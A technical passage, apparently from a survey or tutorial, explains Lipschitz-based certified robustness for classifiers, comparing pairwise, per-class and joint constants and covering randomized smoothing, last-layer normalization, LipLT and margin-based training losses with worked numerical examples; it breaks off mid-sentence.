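When the angle between two logits' gradients is 180°, the input direction that lowers one logit fastest also raises the other fastest, so adding their Lipschitz constants loses nothing. As the angle shrinks, the two logits increasingly rise and fall together, but K_i + K_j is still the bound for logits that move in opposite directions. The bound is therefore loosest for classes that the network scores in similar ways.

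With more than two classes, the weight vectors can't all point away from one another. The best they can do is to spread out equally, like the corners of a triangle for three classes or of a tetrahedron for four. Equally spread unit vectors add up to zero. Taking the product of that sum with any one of them gives 1 + (C − 1) cos θ = 0, so cos θ = −1/(C − 1). The squared length of w_i − w_j is 2 − 2 cos θ = 2C/(C − 1), and the factor lost is

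2 / √(2C/(C − 1)) = √(2(C − 1)/C).

This factor is 1 for two classes, 1.15 for three and 1.34 for ten, where the angle is about 96°. It approaches √2 as the number of classes grows. No other arrangement of C unit vectors has a larger minimum angle, so with ten linear logits of equal steepness, bounding each logit separately always overestimates the Lipschitz constant of some pair's difference by a factor of at least 1.34.

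The joint bound is exact for equally spread vectors. Their joint constant L with L2 outputs is √(C/(C − 1)), so √2 × L equals √(2C/(C − 1)), which is the pairwise constant of every pair. For ten classes, the joint bound and the pairwise constant are both 1.49, while the separate per-class constants give 2.

### Components that several logits share

Weight vectors can also have different lengths and a large part in common, and then the loss has no upper limit. Suppose two linear logits have gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1). Each has a constant of √101 ≈ 10.05, so the sum is 20.1. The difference of the gradients is (0, 2), so K_ij is 2. Changing the first coordinate shifts both logits equally, so it can never change which is larger. With a margin of 1, the separate constants certify a radius of 0.05 and the pairwise constant certifies 0.5. Replacing the 10 by 1,000 reduces the radius from the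 separate constants to 0.0005 and leaves the pairwise radius at 0.5.

The same holds for nonlinear logits. Adding the same function of x to every logit affects K_i and L but not K_ij. It also leaves the softmax probabilities, and therefore the cross-entropy loss, unchanged, so ordinary training does not directly limit the size of that function.

Joint constants have this weakness too. In the example with gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), L is 14.1 and √2 × L is 20. Subtracting the average logit from every logit fixes this example. The gradients become (0, 1) and (0, −1), the logit differences stay the same, and √2 × L drops to 2. With L2 outputs, this subtraction cannot increase L because it is an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector. But it removes only what all the classes share. If two animal classes share a steep component that the vehicle classes lack, some of it remains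 after the subtraction, whereas the pairwise constant for the two animal classes excludes it.

Adding per-class constants can also give a loose bound when the logits are nonlinear, because each logit may be steepest at a different point. Suppose the input x is a single number, f_1 rises with slope 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, f_2 falls with slope 1 between x = 2 and x = 3, and both are flat elsewhere. Both per-class constants are 1, so their sum is 2. But the steep stretches don't overlap, so f_1 − f_2 never changes faster than 1 per unit, and K_12 is 1. If the logits were linear with slopes 1 and −1, the sum would be exact. The joint constant L is based on how fast the logits change together at the same point, so it avoids some of this looseness. Only one logit changes at any point here, so L is 1 and the joint bound is √2. This is still 41% too large, because the bound allows for both logits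 changing at once by equal and opposite amounts.

### A worked example with three classes

Take a classifier with a two-dimensional input x = (x_1, x_2) and three linear logits,

- f_1(x) = x_1 + 2.0,
- f_2(x) = 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2 + 1.4,
- f_3(x) = −x_1 + 0.8.

In this example, the last layer of a network has weight rows (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0) and acts directly on the input. At x = (0, 0) the logits are 2.0, 1.4 and 0.8, so the classifier predicts class 1, with gaps of 0.6 to class 2 and 1.2 to class 3.

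All three rows have length 1, so each per-class constant is 1 and the sum for any pair of classes is 2. The joint constant L for L2 outputs is the spectral norm of the matrix with these rows, which is about 1.654, so √2 × L ≈ 2.34. The pairwise constants are the lengths of the differences between rows. The rows of classes 1 and 2 differ by (0.2, −0.6), which has length 0.632, and those of classes 1 and 3 differ by (2, 0), which has length 2.

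| Constants used | Gap to class 2 / bound | Gap to class 3 / bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.6/2.34 = 0.26 | 1.2/2.34 = 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Separate | 0.6/2 = 0.30 | 1.2/2 = 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Pairwise | 0.6/0.632 = 0.95 | 1.2/2 = 0.60 | 0.60 |

The pairwise radius is exact, as it always is for linear logits. The perturbation (−0.6, 0) lowers f_1 to 1.4 and raises f_3 to 1.4, so the two logits tie at a distance of 0.60. The other two radii are at most half as large for the same classifier and input.

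Here the separate constants give a larger radius than the joint one. If the weight rows are turned to be 120° apart and the three logits at x stay the same, the order reverses. The separate constants still give 0.30, while the joint and pairwise constants both give 0.6/1.73 = 0.35. Neither the joint nor the separate bound is always better, so someone who has both can compute the two radii and keep the larger.

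The joint bound stays loose in the original example even if we change the output norm. With L-infinity outputs, L is 1, the factor is 2 and the radius is 0.30. With L1 outputs, L is about 2.86, the factor is 1 and the radius is 0.21, so the smallest factor gives the smallest radius. No single constant can give a radius above 0.30 here, because a constant that covers every logit difference must be at least 2, the rate at which class 3 can gain on class 1. The formula then applies that rate to class 2's much smaller gap as well. Pairwise constants help because they match each gap with its own rate.

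With pairwise constants, the class that limits the radius need not be the runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit, as in the earlier example with logits of 4, 2.5 and 1. Here class 2 is the runner-up, but class 3 can catch up three times as fast and reaches class 1 sooner. Using only the runner-up's ratio would certify a radius of 0.95, which is wrong because the perturbation (−0.7, 0), well inside that radius, gives logits of 1.3, 0.84 and 1.5 and changes the prediction to class 3. Unequal per-class constants can cause the same error.

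Both papers that introduced these certificates check every class. Proposition 2 of Tsuzuku and colleagues, a pairwise certificate that uses the rows of the last layer, requires its inequality for all the other classes, and Leino and colleagues take a maximum over all of them. (In a deep network the difference between two rows has to be multiplied by a constant for the layers below, which makes the pairwise constant inexact.)

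### Randomized smoothing as a Lipschitz certificate

For some classifiers, adding per-class constants loses no tightness in the worst case. The best-known example is randomized smoothing, which works with any base classifier and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input x. Let p_c(x) be the probability that the base classifier assigns class c to the noisy input. The smoothed classifier predicts the class with the largest p_c(x).

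The usual certificate takes Φ⁻¹(p_c) as the score of class c, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ⁻¹, also called the probit function, is increasing, so applying it doesn't change which class wins. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman et al., 2019) proves that each of these scores has the L2 Lipschitz constant 1/σ, whatever the base classifier is.

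1. Let Z be the noise divided by σ. If x moves in a direction u of length 1, p_c changes at the rate 1/σ times the average of Z · u, counting only the noisy copies that the base classifier labels c.
2. For a given value of p_c, this average is largest if the base classifier assigns c to exactly those copies for which Z · u is largest. Those copies fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. With any other arrangement, one could exchange some copies with a low Z · u for the same share of copies with a higher one and raise the average.
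3. For a half-space, the average equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p_c)), where φ is the bell-shaped density of the normal distribution.
4. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p_c is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_c)). Multiplying the two cancels φ and leaves 1/σ.

If the base classifier's region for class c is a half-space containing x, with its boundary at distance t from x, then p_c = Φ(t/σ) and the score is t/σ, the distance to the boundary in noise standard deviations. Moving x one unit straight toward the boundary lowers the score by exactly 1/σ.

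Suppose class A has the highest probability, p_A, and class B has the second highest, p_B. Their per-class constants add up to 2/σ, which gives the radius from the previous section, (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, had derived this radius using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the most powerful statistical tests. They later noted that it also follows from the Lipschitz constant 1/σ. Every class has the same constant, so the runner-up class always limits the radius.

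For example, let σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) = −1.64, and the certified L2 radius is 0.25 × 2.93 = 0.73.

### Why the smoothing radius cannot be larger

Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius follows from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation longer than the radius, they use two half-spaces facing each other to construct a base classifier that has the same two probabilities at x but whose smoothed prediction changes.

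With the numbers above, suppose that along any chosen direction the base classifier assigns class A to every point up to 0.64 from x, including everything behind x, class B to every point beyond 0.82, and other classes to the strip in between. A noisy copy of x then falls in A's region with probability Φ(0.64/0.5) = 0.9 and in B's region with probability 0.05, as required. As x moves in the chosen direction, it crosses A's boundary and gets closer to B's. The certified radius is the average of the distances to the two boundaries, (0.64 + 0.82)/2 = 0.73. At that distance, x is halfway between the boundaries and both classes have a probability of about 43%, with the remaining 14% in the strip. If x moves any further, B becomes the most likely class.

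All along this path, A's score falls and B's rises, each at its maximum rate of 1/σ. This corresponds to the 180° row of the table for linear logits, where the factor lost is 1. The example requires p_A + p_B ≤ 1 so that the two half-spaces don't overlap. The actual probabilities always satisfy this condition.

"Tight" therefore means tight for the worst base classifier compatible with two numbers. The base classifier in use may be much better, but proving a larger radius requires more information about it. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo et al., 2023) uses the Lipschitz constant of the base classifier's scores. The noise-averaged scores have two valid Lipschitz bounds, one from the smoothing and one from the base classifier. When the two bounds are equal, combining them gives a bound 21% lower than either, which makes the radius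 about 26% larger. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon et al., 2025) also derives a new radius that accounts for the base network's Lipschitz constant.

The probabilities can also serve as scores without the probit function. By step 3 of the proof, p_c changes at a rate of at most φ(0)/σ ≈ 0.399/σ, which it reaches when p_c is one half. Two such constants add up to 0.798/σ. The 2023 paper also bounds the joint constant of all the probabilities by 0.564/σ, measuring outputs in the L2 norm, and multiplying this by √2 gives 0.798/σ again. Both calculations give the radius 1.253 × σ × (p_A − p_B), which is the simpler smoothing certificate with a ceiling. Salman and colleagues used a per-class constant twice as large, 0.798/σ, which halves that radius. They state that the certificates with and without the probit function agree when p_A and p_B are close.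 For probabilities near one half, the radii do agree with the smaller constant, but they differ by a factor of two with theirs.

### Estimating the two probabilities

Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, so practitioners estimate them by sampling. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues still holds with a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B. Salman and colleagues draw 100,000 noisy copies per image and accept a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A at that confidence level is only 0.99993, whose probit is 3.81. If one also replaces p_B by its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, the radius becomes σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A) and can't exceed about 3.8σ.

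Replacing p_B in this way is common because it leaves only one probability to estimate. It amounts to assuming that all the votes A doesn't receive go to a single rival. In the example with p_A = 0.9, the replacement reduces the radius from 0.73 to 0.64. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2, it certifies nothing because A has no majority, while the formula with both probabilities gives 0.18 for the same noise. The difference matters most when the noise is strong and spreads the votes over many classes. On a sample of ImageNet images with σ = 0.5, the 2023 paper by Delattre and colleagues found that the radius from both probabilities was more than twice the radius from p_A alone. At σ = 0.6, the radius from p_A alone was zero, while the radius from both was still positive.

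Using both probabilities again makes it unsafe to check only the runner-up, because the class with the second-most votes in a sample may not be the class with the second-highest probability. The 2025 paper shows with a counterexample that dividing the permitted error between the top two classes alone doesn't give the promised confidence. A standard correction divides it among all the classes. For ImageNet, this leaves a permitted error of one in a million for each class, which widens the confidence intervals and shrinks the radii. The paper instead merges rarely chosen classes into one group. An upper bound on the group's total probability holds for every class in it, so the permitted error is divided among far fewer bounds.

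More noise lowers the Lipschitz constant 1/σ, but it also makes the base classifier's votes less decisive, which shrinks the gap between the scores. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues found that σ = 0.25 gave the best certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5, with 49% certified accuracy and 67% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 3, σ = 1 was best, with 12% certified accuracy and 44% ordinary accuracy.

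## Computing pairwise constants from the last layer

Pairwise constants can give much larger radii than per-class or joint ones, but the tightest K_ij of a deep network is computationally hard to find. The usual way around this is to split the network just before its last layer. Most classifiers end in a linear layer, so one can write the logits as

f(x) = Wg(x) + b.

Here g is the rest of the network, which turns the input into a list of m numbers called features. The matrix W has one row of m weights per class, w_1 to w_C, and b is a fixed vector. We can bound K_ij in three steps.

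1. Between two inputs x and x′, the difference f_i − f_j changes by (w_i − w_j) · (g(x) − g(x′)), because b cancels.
2. By the dual-norm inequality, the size of this change is at most ‖w_i − w_j‖₂ × ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂.
3. If L_g is a Lipschitz constant of g, the second factor is at most L_g × ‖x − x′‖.

Therefore

K_ij ≤ L_g × ‖w_i − w_j‖₂.

Tsuzuku and colleagues based their Proposition 2 on this bound and used it for all the radii in their experiments. The L2 norm in the formula applies to the features, so the input can be measured in any norm. If L_g bounds the L2 change in the features per unit of L-infinity change in the input, the same row distances give an L-infinity radius.

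The ratio (f_y − f_j)/‖w_y − w_j‖₂ in the formula is the exact distance from g(x) to the boundary between classes y and j, because the classifier is linear in feature space. Since g stretches distances by at most L_g, the input has to move at least 1/L_g times that distance to reach the boundary. Any looseness in the certificate therefore comes from g rather than the last layer.

With the same L_g, row distances give a radius at least as large as per-class or joint constants do, because K_ij ≤ K_i + K_j and K_ij ≤ √2 × L also hold for the last layer alone.

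### The cost of all the pairs

A single matrix product gives all the row distances. Let G = WWᵀ, the C-by-C matrix whose entry G_ij is w_i · w_j. Then

‖w_i − w_j‖² = G_ii + G_jj − 2G_ij.

In the earlier three-class example, the rows are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0). The diagonal entries of G are all 1, and G_12 = 0.8, G_13 = −1 and G_23 = −0.8. The squared distances are 0.4, 4 and 3.6, so the distances are 0.632, 2 and 1.897. If these rows act on the features of a 1-Lipschitz network instead of directly on the input, the three distances are still valid pairwise constants.

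For 1,000 classes and, say, 2,048 features, the product takes about two billion multiplications and gives all 499,500 distances. W doesn't change after training, so this has to happen only once, and each new input then needs just 999 divisions. (If two rows are almost identical, the formula subtracts nearly equal numbers and loses precision, so it is safer to subtract the rows first and then compute the length.)

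### Last Layer Normalization

Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks often constrain the last layer in the same way as the others. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) describes the resulting rows of W as perpendicular to one another and of length 1. Any two rows are then exactly √2 apart, so row distances and the joint constant give the same radius, the margin divided by √2.

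Singla and colleagues argue that perpendicular rows make it hard to learn many classes. Suppose training needs to raise the logit of class l for some image. The row w_l can't grow longer, so it has to turn toward the image's features. The other rows (99 of them if there are 100 classes) must turn too to stay perpendicular to w_l, which disturbs what the network has learned about their classes.

The argument is somewhat overstated when there are more features than classes. In two dimensions, turning (1, 0) by 10 degrees forces (0, 1) to turn by 10 degrees, but in three dimensions, the first row can turn toward the third axis while the second stays where it is. The conflict arises only for the part of the image's features that lies along the other classes' rows.

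Singla and colleagues' alternative, Last Layer Normalization, keeps each row of W at length 1 but lets it point in any direction. W no longer has to be 1-Lipschitz, so dividing the margin by √2 is no longer valid. If 100 unit rows pointed nearly the same way, the spectral norm of W would be close to 10 and the joint bound close to 14. The distance between two unit rows is never more than 2, so they certify with row distances instead.

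They also tried leaving the rows unconstrained, but the rows often grew long and the certificates shrank. This is probably because longer rows reduce the training loss without moving any boundary, so training does less to push the boundaries away from the training images. Length alone can't be the cause, since multiplying all the logits by the same number leaves every radius unchanged.

The experiments used LipConvnets, a family of 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks, at eight depths. For each depth, Singla and colleagues trained one version with the orthogonal last layer and one with Last Layer Normalization, using the same convolutions and activation function. The table gives the results on CIFAR-100 in percent, with the gain in percentage points in brackets.

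| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified robust accuracy at L2 radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LipConvnet-5 | 42.71 → 45.86 (+3.15) | 27.86 → 31.93 (+4.07) |
| LipConvnet-10 | 43.72 → 46.88 (+3.16) | 29.39 → 33.32 (+3.93) |
| LipConvnet-15 | 42.92 → 47.72 (+4.80) | 28.81 → 33.52 (+4.71) |
| LipConvnet-20 | 43.06 → 46.86 (+3.80) | 29.34 → 33.48 (+4.14) |
| LipConvnet-25 | 43.37 → 46.32 (+2.95) | 28.59 → 32.87 (+4.28) |
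| LipConvnet-30 | 42.87 → 46.18 (+3.31) | 28.74 → 32.82 (+4.08) |
| LipConvnet-35 | 42.42 → 45.22 (+2.80) | 28.34 → 32.10 (+3.76) |
| LipConvnet-40 | 41.84 → 42.94 (+1.10) | 28.00 → 29.71 (+1.71) |

Both measures rose at every depth, most for LipConvnet-15 and least for LipConvnet-40. When Singla and colleagues also replaced the activation function, LipConvnet-40 reached 45.84% and 32.79%, so its small gain probably has more to do with the difficulty of training very deep networks than with the last layer. On CIFAR-10, they found no significant gain from Last Layer Normalization. This fits their explanation, since with ten classes each row has only nine others to be perpendicular to. It also fits a slightly different explanation, that perpendicular rows make every pair of classes equally different, while CIFAR-100 contains many similar pairs, such as maple and oak trees, whose rows might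 work better close together.

The method changes both the training constraint and the certificate, so a tighter certificate alone can't explain the gain. Certifying the original networks with row distances would not have changed their radii, because their rows are already √2 apart. Freeing the rows also doesn't guarantee a smaller divisor, since two unit-length rows that point in opposite directions are 2 apart.

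Much of the rise in certified accuracy comes from the rise in ordinary accuracy, which does not depend on the certificate. With the orthogonal last layer, LipConvnet-15 had a certified radius of at least 36/255 on 67% of the images it labeled correctly. If that share had stayed the same, the higher ordinary accuracy would have added 3.2 points of certified accuracy. The remaining 1.5 points came from the share rising to 70%. The row-distance certificate made useful radii possible for a last layer that is easier to train.

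### Rows at equal distances

In 2023, Brau and colleagues took almost the opposite approach with an output layer for signed distance classifiers, whose margin is meant to equal the distance to the boundary. Their unitary pair difference layer keeps every two rows of W exactly 1 apart. This is meant to give every logit difference a gradient of norm 1, so that the certified radius equals the margin.

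The last layer's rows alone can't ensure that the gradient of f_i − f_j with respect to the input has norm 1 everywhere. That gradient is Jᵀ(w_i − w_j), where J is the Jacobian of g, so its norm is 1 everywhere only if Jᵀ preserves the length of w_i − w_j at every input. Networks of orthogonal layers can come close to this if the layers don't widen, because a layer with more outputs than inputs can't preserve the length of every gradient that passes back through it.

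Dividing a matrix with perpendicular unit rows by √2 gives one such output layer. The radii stay the same, because the margins and the divisor both shrink by a factor of √2. In general, rows at equal distances from one another form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle, a regular tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional counterpart. Shifting the whole simplex changes no logit difference, so training can change these differences only through the simplex's orientation and the constants in b. This design makes the gradients of all the logit differences equally long but, unlike Last Layer Normalization, it cannot place similar classes closer together.

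### Bounding logit differences through the whole network

Splitting the network at the last layer gives the exact K_ij only if, somewhere in the input space, g changes at its maximum rate L_g in the direction w_i − w_j. If g stretches some feature directions more than others, the bound can be much too large.

For example, suppose g multiplies the first of two inputs by 3, leaves the second unchanged and then applies the ReLU to both. Then L_g = 3, and if w_i − w_j = (0, 1), the last-layer formula gives a constant of 3. But the logit difference depends only on the second feature, which never changes faster than the input, so the true constant is 1. Unlike networks with ordinary weights, an orthogonal network avoids this overestimate to the extent that its output changes at the same rate in every feature direction.

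Fazlyab and colleagues recover part of the loss with a method called LipLT, which follows each row difference back through the earlier layers. It starts by splitting the activation function into a linear part and a remainder. For the ReLU, the split is

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

Take a network with one hidden layer, whose weight matrix is A, and let v = w_i − w_j. Apart from constants, the logit difference is v · ReLU(Ax), which equals half of v · Ax plus half of v · |Ax|. The first part is linear, so its exact constant is ‖Aᵀv‖/2. The second has a constant of at most ‖v‖ × ‖A‖/2, because taking absolute values never increases distances. Adding the two gives

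K_ij ≤ ½‖Aᵀv‖ + ½‖v‖ × ‖A‖.

The last-layer formula gives ‖v‖ × ‖A‖. The LipLT bound is the average of this product and ‖Aᵀv‖, the constant the network would have without its ReLU. Since ‖Aᵀv‖ is at most ‖v‖ × ‖A‖, the LipLT bound is never larger than the last-layer one. In the example, ‖Aᵀv‖ = 1 and ‖v‖ × ‖A‖ = 3, so the LipLT bound is 2.

With a second hidden layer, the bound is an average of four terms. If A₁ is the first weight matrix and A₂ the second, they are

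- ‖v‖ × ‖A₂‖ × ‖A₁‖,
- ‖v‖ × ‖A₂A₁‖,
- ‖A₂ᵀv‖ × ‖A₁‖,
- ‖A₁ᵀA₂ᵀv‖.

Each term comes from cutting the chain of layers into blocks, multiplying the matrices within each block, and then multiplying the norms of the results. The first term is the plain product of the layer norms, and no other term is larger. Each additional ReLU layer doubles the number of terms, but a recursion computes their average from a number of norms that grows only quadratically with depth. Fazlyab and colleagues compute many of these norms in parallel on a GPU, which reduces the running time for a single constant to the same order as the product rule's.

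They tested LipLT on networks they had trained to have large certified radii. The table gives the average bound over all pairs of classes, with all three kinds of constant computed by LipLT. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Pairwise K_ij | K_i + K_j | √2 × L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64.10 | 212.68 | 419.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.26 | 18.30 | 23.43 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 9.46 | 14.77 | 60.37 |

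The average pairwise constant is 1.6 to 3.3 times smaller than the sum of the per-class constants, and 2.1 to 6.5 times smaller than the joint bound. The joint bound is the loosest on all three datasets, although for 1-Lipschitz networks it is usually tighter than the bound from separate constants.

The improvement over the product rule is at least as large. The product rule gives √2 × L values of 2,760 on MNIST, 140 on CIFAR-10 and 2,057 on Tiny-ImageNet, 6 to 34 times the LipLT values. At an L2 radius of 1.58 on MNIST, the product rule certified barely 1% of the test images, while the network's certified robust accuracy with LipLT was 63%.

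The comparison between the three kinds of constant favors the pairwise one, because the network was trained for large radii computed from pairwise constants. That training does little to limit components that all the logits share, and these components loosen only the other two bounds. The table compares only upper bounds, so it doesn't show how close any of them is to the true constant. Because each number is an average over all pairs, it doesn't translate directly into a radius, which depends on the one rival class that limits it.

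LipLT's main drawback is how much computation it needs when there are many classes. The calculations for different pairs overlap a lot, but each row difference still has to go back through all the layers separately, and this has to be repeated during training as the weights change. That is manageable for the 45 pairs of MNIST or CIFAR-10, but Tiny-ImageNet has 19,900. For training on Tiny-ImageNet, Fazlyab and colleagues went back to the last-layer formula and used LipLT only to compute L_g.

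### Certificates in recent networks

Researchers still describe their certificates in different ways. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BRONet, a network built from orthogonal convolutions, and uses the joint certificate, in which the radius is the margin divided by √2 × L. Hu and colleagues describe a pairwise certificate for LipNeXt, a network with up to two billion parameters. They split a problem with N classes into N − 1 two-class problems, compute a radius for each as the score divided by its Lipschitz bound K, and keep the smallest. They call this "one-vs-rest", but having N − 1 problems is consistent with comparing the predicted class with each rival in turn. They leave K general, so their description allows either row distances or a constant of √2 for every pair.

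Dividing the margin by the distance between rows gives the same radius as dividing by √2 if the last layer has perpendicular unit rows. For any other last layer with a spectral norm of at most 1, using row distances can only increase the radius, and it requires no retraining. For example, two rows of equal length at an angle of 60 degrees, scaled so that their matrix has spectral norm 1, are 0.82 apart. Dividing by this distance instead of by √2 makes the radius 73% larger.

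## Training for large certified radii

A smaller Lipschitz constant increases the radius that a given margin certifies, but the margin itself comes from training. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins gives certificates that are correct but close to zero. The usual remedy is to apply the radius formula in reverse. With a joint constant L, an input has a certified radius above ε exactly when its margin exceeds

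√2 × L × ε.

In training, y is the correct class, so the margin M = f_y − max over j ≠ y of f_j is negative for a misclassified input. Certified robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of inputs for which M exceeds √2·L·ε. Most L2 results are reported at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42), which require margins of about 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 when L = 1.

### Where cross-entropy falls short

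The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. With two classes it equals log(1 + e^(−M)), and the gradient that pushes M upward has size 1/(1 + e^M). This is 0.50 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. Singla and colleagues point out that once the loss is small, its gradients no longer widen the margin, even if the network could learn a larger one. The margin at which this happens doesn't depend on L, so it isn't tied to any radius.

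In 1-Lipschitz networks, the cross-entropy loss often doesn't get very small. Lai and colleagues found no training image with a margin above 2. Even if an image has a margin of 2 over each of nine rival classes, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of only 45%, so the gradient is still large. It is also almost the same size for every image. With equal margins over the nine rivals, the gradient with respect to the correct logit has magnitude 0.88 at a margin of 0.2 and 0.77 at a margin of 1. If the target radius requires a margin of 0.6, much of the gradient comes from images that already exceed it.

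The simplest loss with a target radius ε is the hinge loss, max(0, √2·L·ε − M). Its gradient with respect to the margin M is −1 for every input whose certified radius is below ε and zero for the rest. For inputs below the target, minimizing the loss raises the correct logit and lowers the largest wrong one.

### Adding the required margin to the wrong logits

Lipschitz-margin training, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, is a smoother version of the same idea. It adds √2·L·ε to every wrong logit and then applies ordinary cross-entropy:

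loss = −log( e^(f_y) / (e^(f_y) + Σ over j ≠ y of e^(f_j + √2·L·ε)) ).

Lipschitz-margin training adds √2εL to every logit except the correct one before computing the loss, where L is an upper bound on the network's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant. The correct logit then remains the largest only if the input has a certified radius above ε. Because the loss depends on L, training lowers L while raising the margins, unless the architecture fixes L.

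Leino and colleagues leave the logits unchanged and add one more, for an abstention class written ⊥. Their networks are called GloRo Nets, short for "globally robust". If k is the predicted class, the new logit is

f_⊥ = max over j ≠ k of (f_j + K_kj × ε).

The abstention logit f_⊥ is the highest value that any rival class's logit could reach, relative to the predicted class, within a distance ε of the input. If f_⊥ is the largest logit, the network abstains. Otherwise, its prediction is certified at ε. The abstention class is never the correct label in training, so ordinary cross-entropy over the C + 1 logits penalizes every input that is misclassified or lacks a certificate.

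For example, consider the logits 2.0, 1.6 and 0.5, where class 1 is correct, with Lipschitz constant L = 1 and target radius ε = 0.5. The margin is 0.4, so the certified radius is 0.4/√2 = 0.28, but the target requires a margin of 0.707. Lipschitz-margin training adds 0.707 to the two incorrect logits, giving 2.0, 2.31 and 1.21. With √2 as the constant for every pair of classes, GloRo keeps the three original logits and adds a fourth, 1.6 + 0.707 = 2.31, which is the largest, so the network abstains. The table shows the loss and the size of its gradient with respect to each quantity.

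| | Cross-entropy | Lipschitz-margin training | GloRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.18 |
| Push up on class 1 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Push down on class 2 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Push down on class 3 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Push down on L, if it can change | 0 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

Lipschitz-margin training increases the gradients on both wrong classes' logits by the same proportion. GloRo concentrates the gradient on class 2, the class that sets the abstention logit. Both losses continue to encourage a larger radius after the target is reached. If the first logit rises to 3.0, the radius is 0.99, almost twice the target, but Lipschitz-margin training still pushes that logit upward with a gradient of magnitude 0.40.

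When a GloRo network misclassifies an input and the correct class comes second, the correct class's logit usually determines the abstention logit f_⊥, so pushing f_⊥ down partly cancels the upward push on the correct logit. Leino and colleagues got better results from a variant that separates these two goals. It applies cross-entropy to the original logits and adds a penalty, with an adjustable weight, for how much f_⊥ changes the output probabilities. The penalty doesn't use the correct label.

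### A temperature, and an offset for each class

Brau and colleagues describe an extension of Lipschitz-margin training that Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert published in 2022. It subtracts an offset m from the correct logit, divides all the logits by a temperature t, computes the cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t:

loss = t × log(1 + Σ over j ≠ y of e^((f_j − f_y + m)/t)).

Subtracting m from the correct logit is equivalent to adding m to all the wrong ones, so the formula with m = √2·L·ε and t = 1 is Lipschitz-margin training. As t approaches zero, it becomes the hinge loss. In the example, t = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.312, compared with 0.307 for the hinge loss, and the push on class 2 rises from 0.48 to 0.96. The push falls to 0.001 once the first logit reaches 3.0. At a higher temperature, training keeps widening margins that are already sufficient, which fits Brau and colleagues'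 observation that higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower ordinary accuracy.

When there are many classes, the extra push in GloRo can keep switching from one rival class to another. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) counted how often an image's second-highest class changed from one epoch (one pass through the training images) to the next. During the first 100 epochs, it changed for more than 30% of images on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but for only about 10% on CIFAR-10. Pushing one rival down may let another rise, so each epoch may reverse some of the previous epoch's progress.

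Their loss, Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), gives each wrong class its own offset. First it computes the current radius with respect to each class,

κ_i = (f_y − f_i) / K_yi,

and limits it to the range from 0 to ε. Call the result ε_i. The loss is then

−log( e^(f_y) / (e^(f_y) + Σ over i ≠ y of e^(f_i + ε_i × K_yi)) ).

There are three cases. A class that is ahead of the correct one gets no offset, so for that pair the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. If κ_i is between 0 and ε, the offset raises the class's logit to equal the correct one's. If κ_i is larger than ε, the class gets the full offset ε × K_yi and stays behind. In the example, class 2 rises from 1.6 to 2.0 and class 3 from 0.5 to 1.21. If 20 rivals have κ_i between 0 and ε, all 20 are raised to the same value and their logits receive equal gradients. Training has to treat ε_i as a constant when computing gradients, because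 otherwise f_i + ε_i × K_yi would equal f_y in the second case and f_i would drop out of the loss.

### Rewarding the radius directly

Another approach keeps cross-entropy and adds a separate term for the radius. Singla and colleagues' version for 1-Lipschitz networks, certificate regularization, subtracts a multiple of the certified radius:

loss = cross-entropy − γ × max(0, M)/√2.

The max limits the reward to correctly classified inputs. In experiments without it, the term put so much weight on misclassified inputs that the certificates of correctly classified ones stayed small. Combined with a new activation function, certificate regularization raised the certified robust accuracy of a LipConvnet-15 on CIFAR-10 by 5.81 points at a radius of 108/255 and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.29 points.

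Lai and colleagues object that the reward starts abruptly at the decision boundary and that its gradient grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. The first point is right, since the gradient jumps from zero to its full size when an input crosses to the correct side of the boundary. The second holds only if the gradient is taken with respect to the probability, which barely changes when the margin is already large. With respect to the margin, the gradient has magnitude γ/√2 for every correctly classified input. The practical drawback is that the gradient is as large for an input far beyond any useful radius as for one that has only just become correct.

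Fazlyab and colleagues also reward the radius of correctly labeled inputs, but they use pairwise constants. The exact radius is the smallest of the ratios (f_y − f_i)/K_yi, so its gradient involves only one rival at a time. They replace it with a soft minimum,

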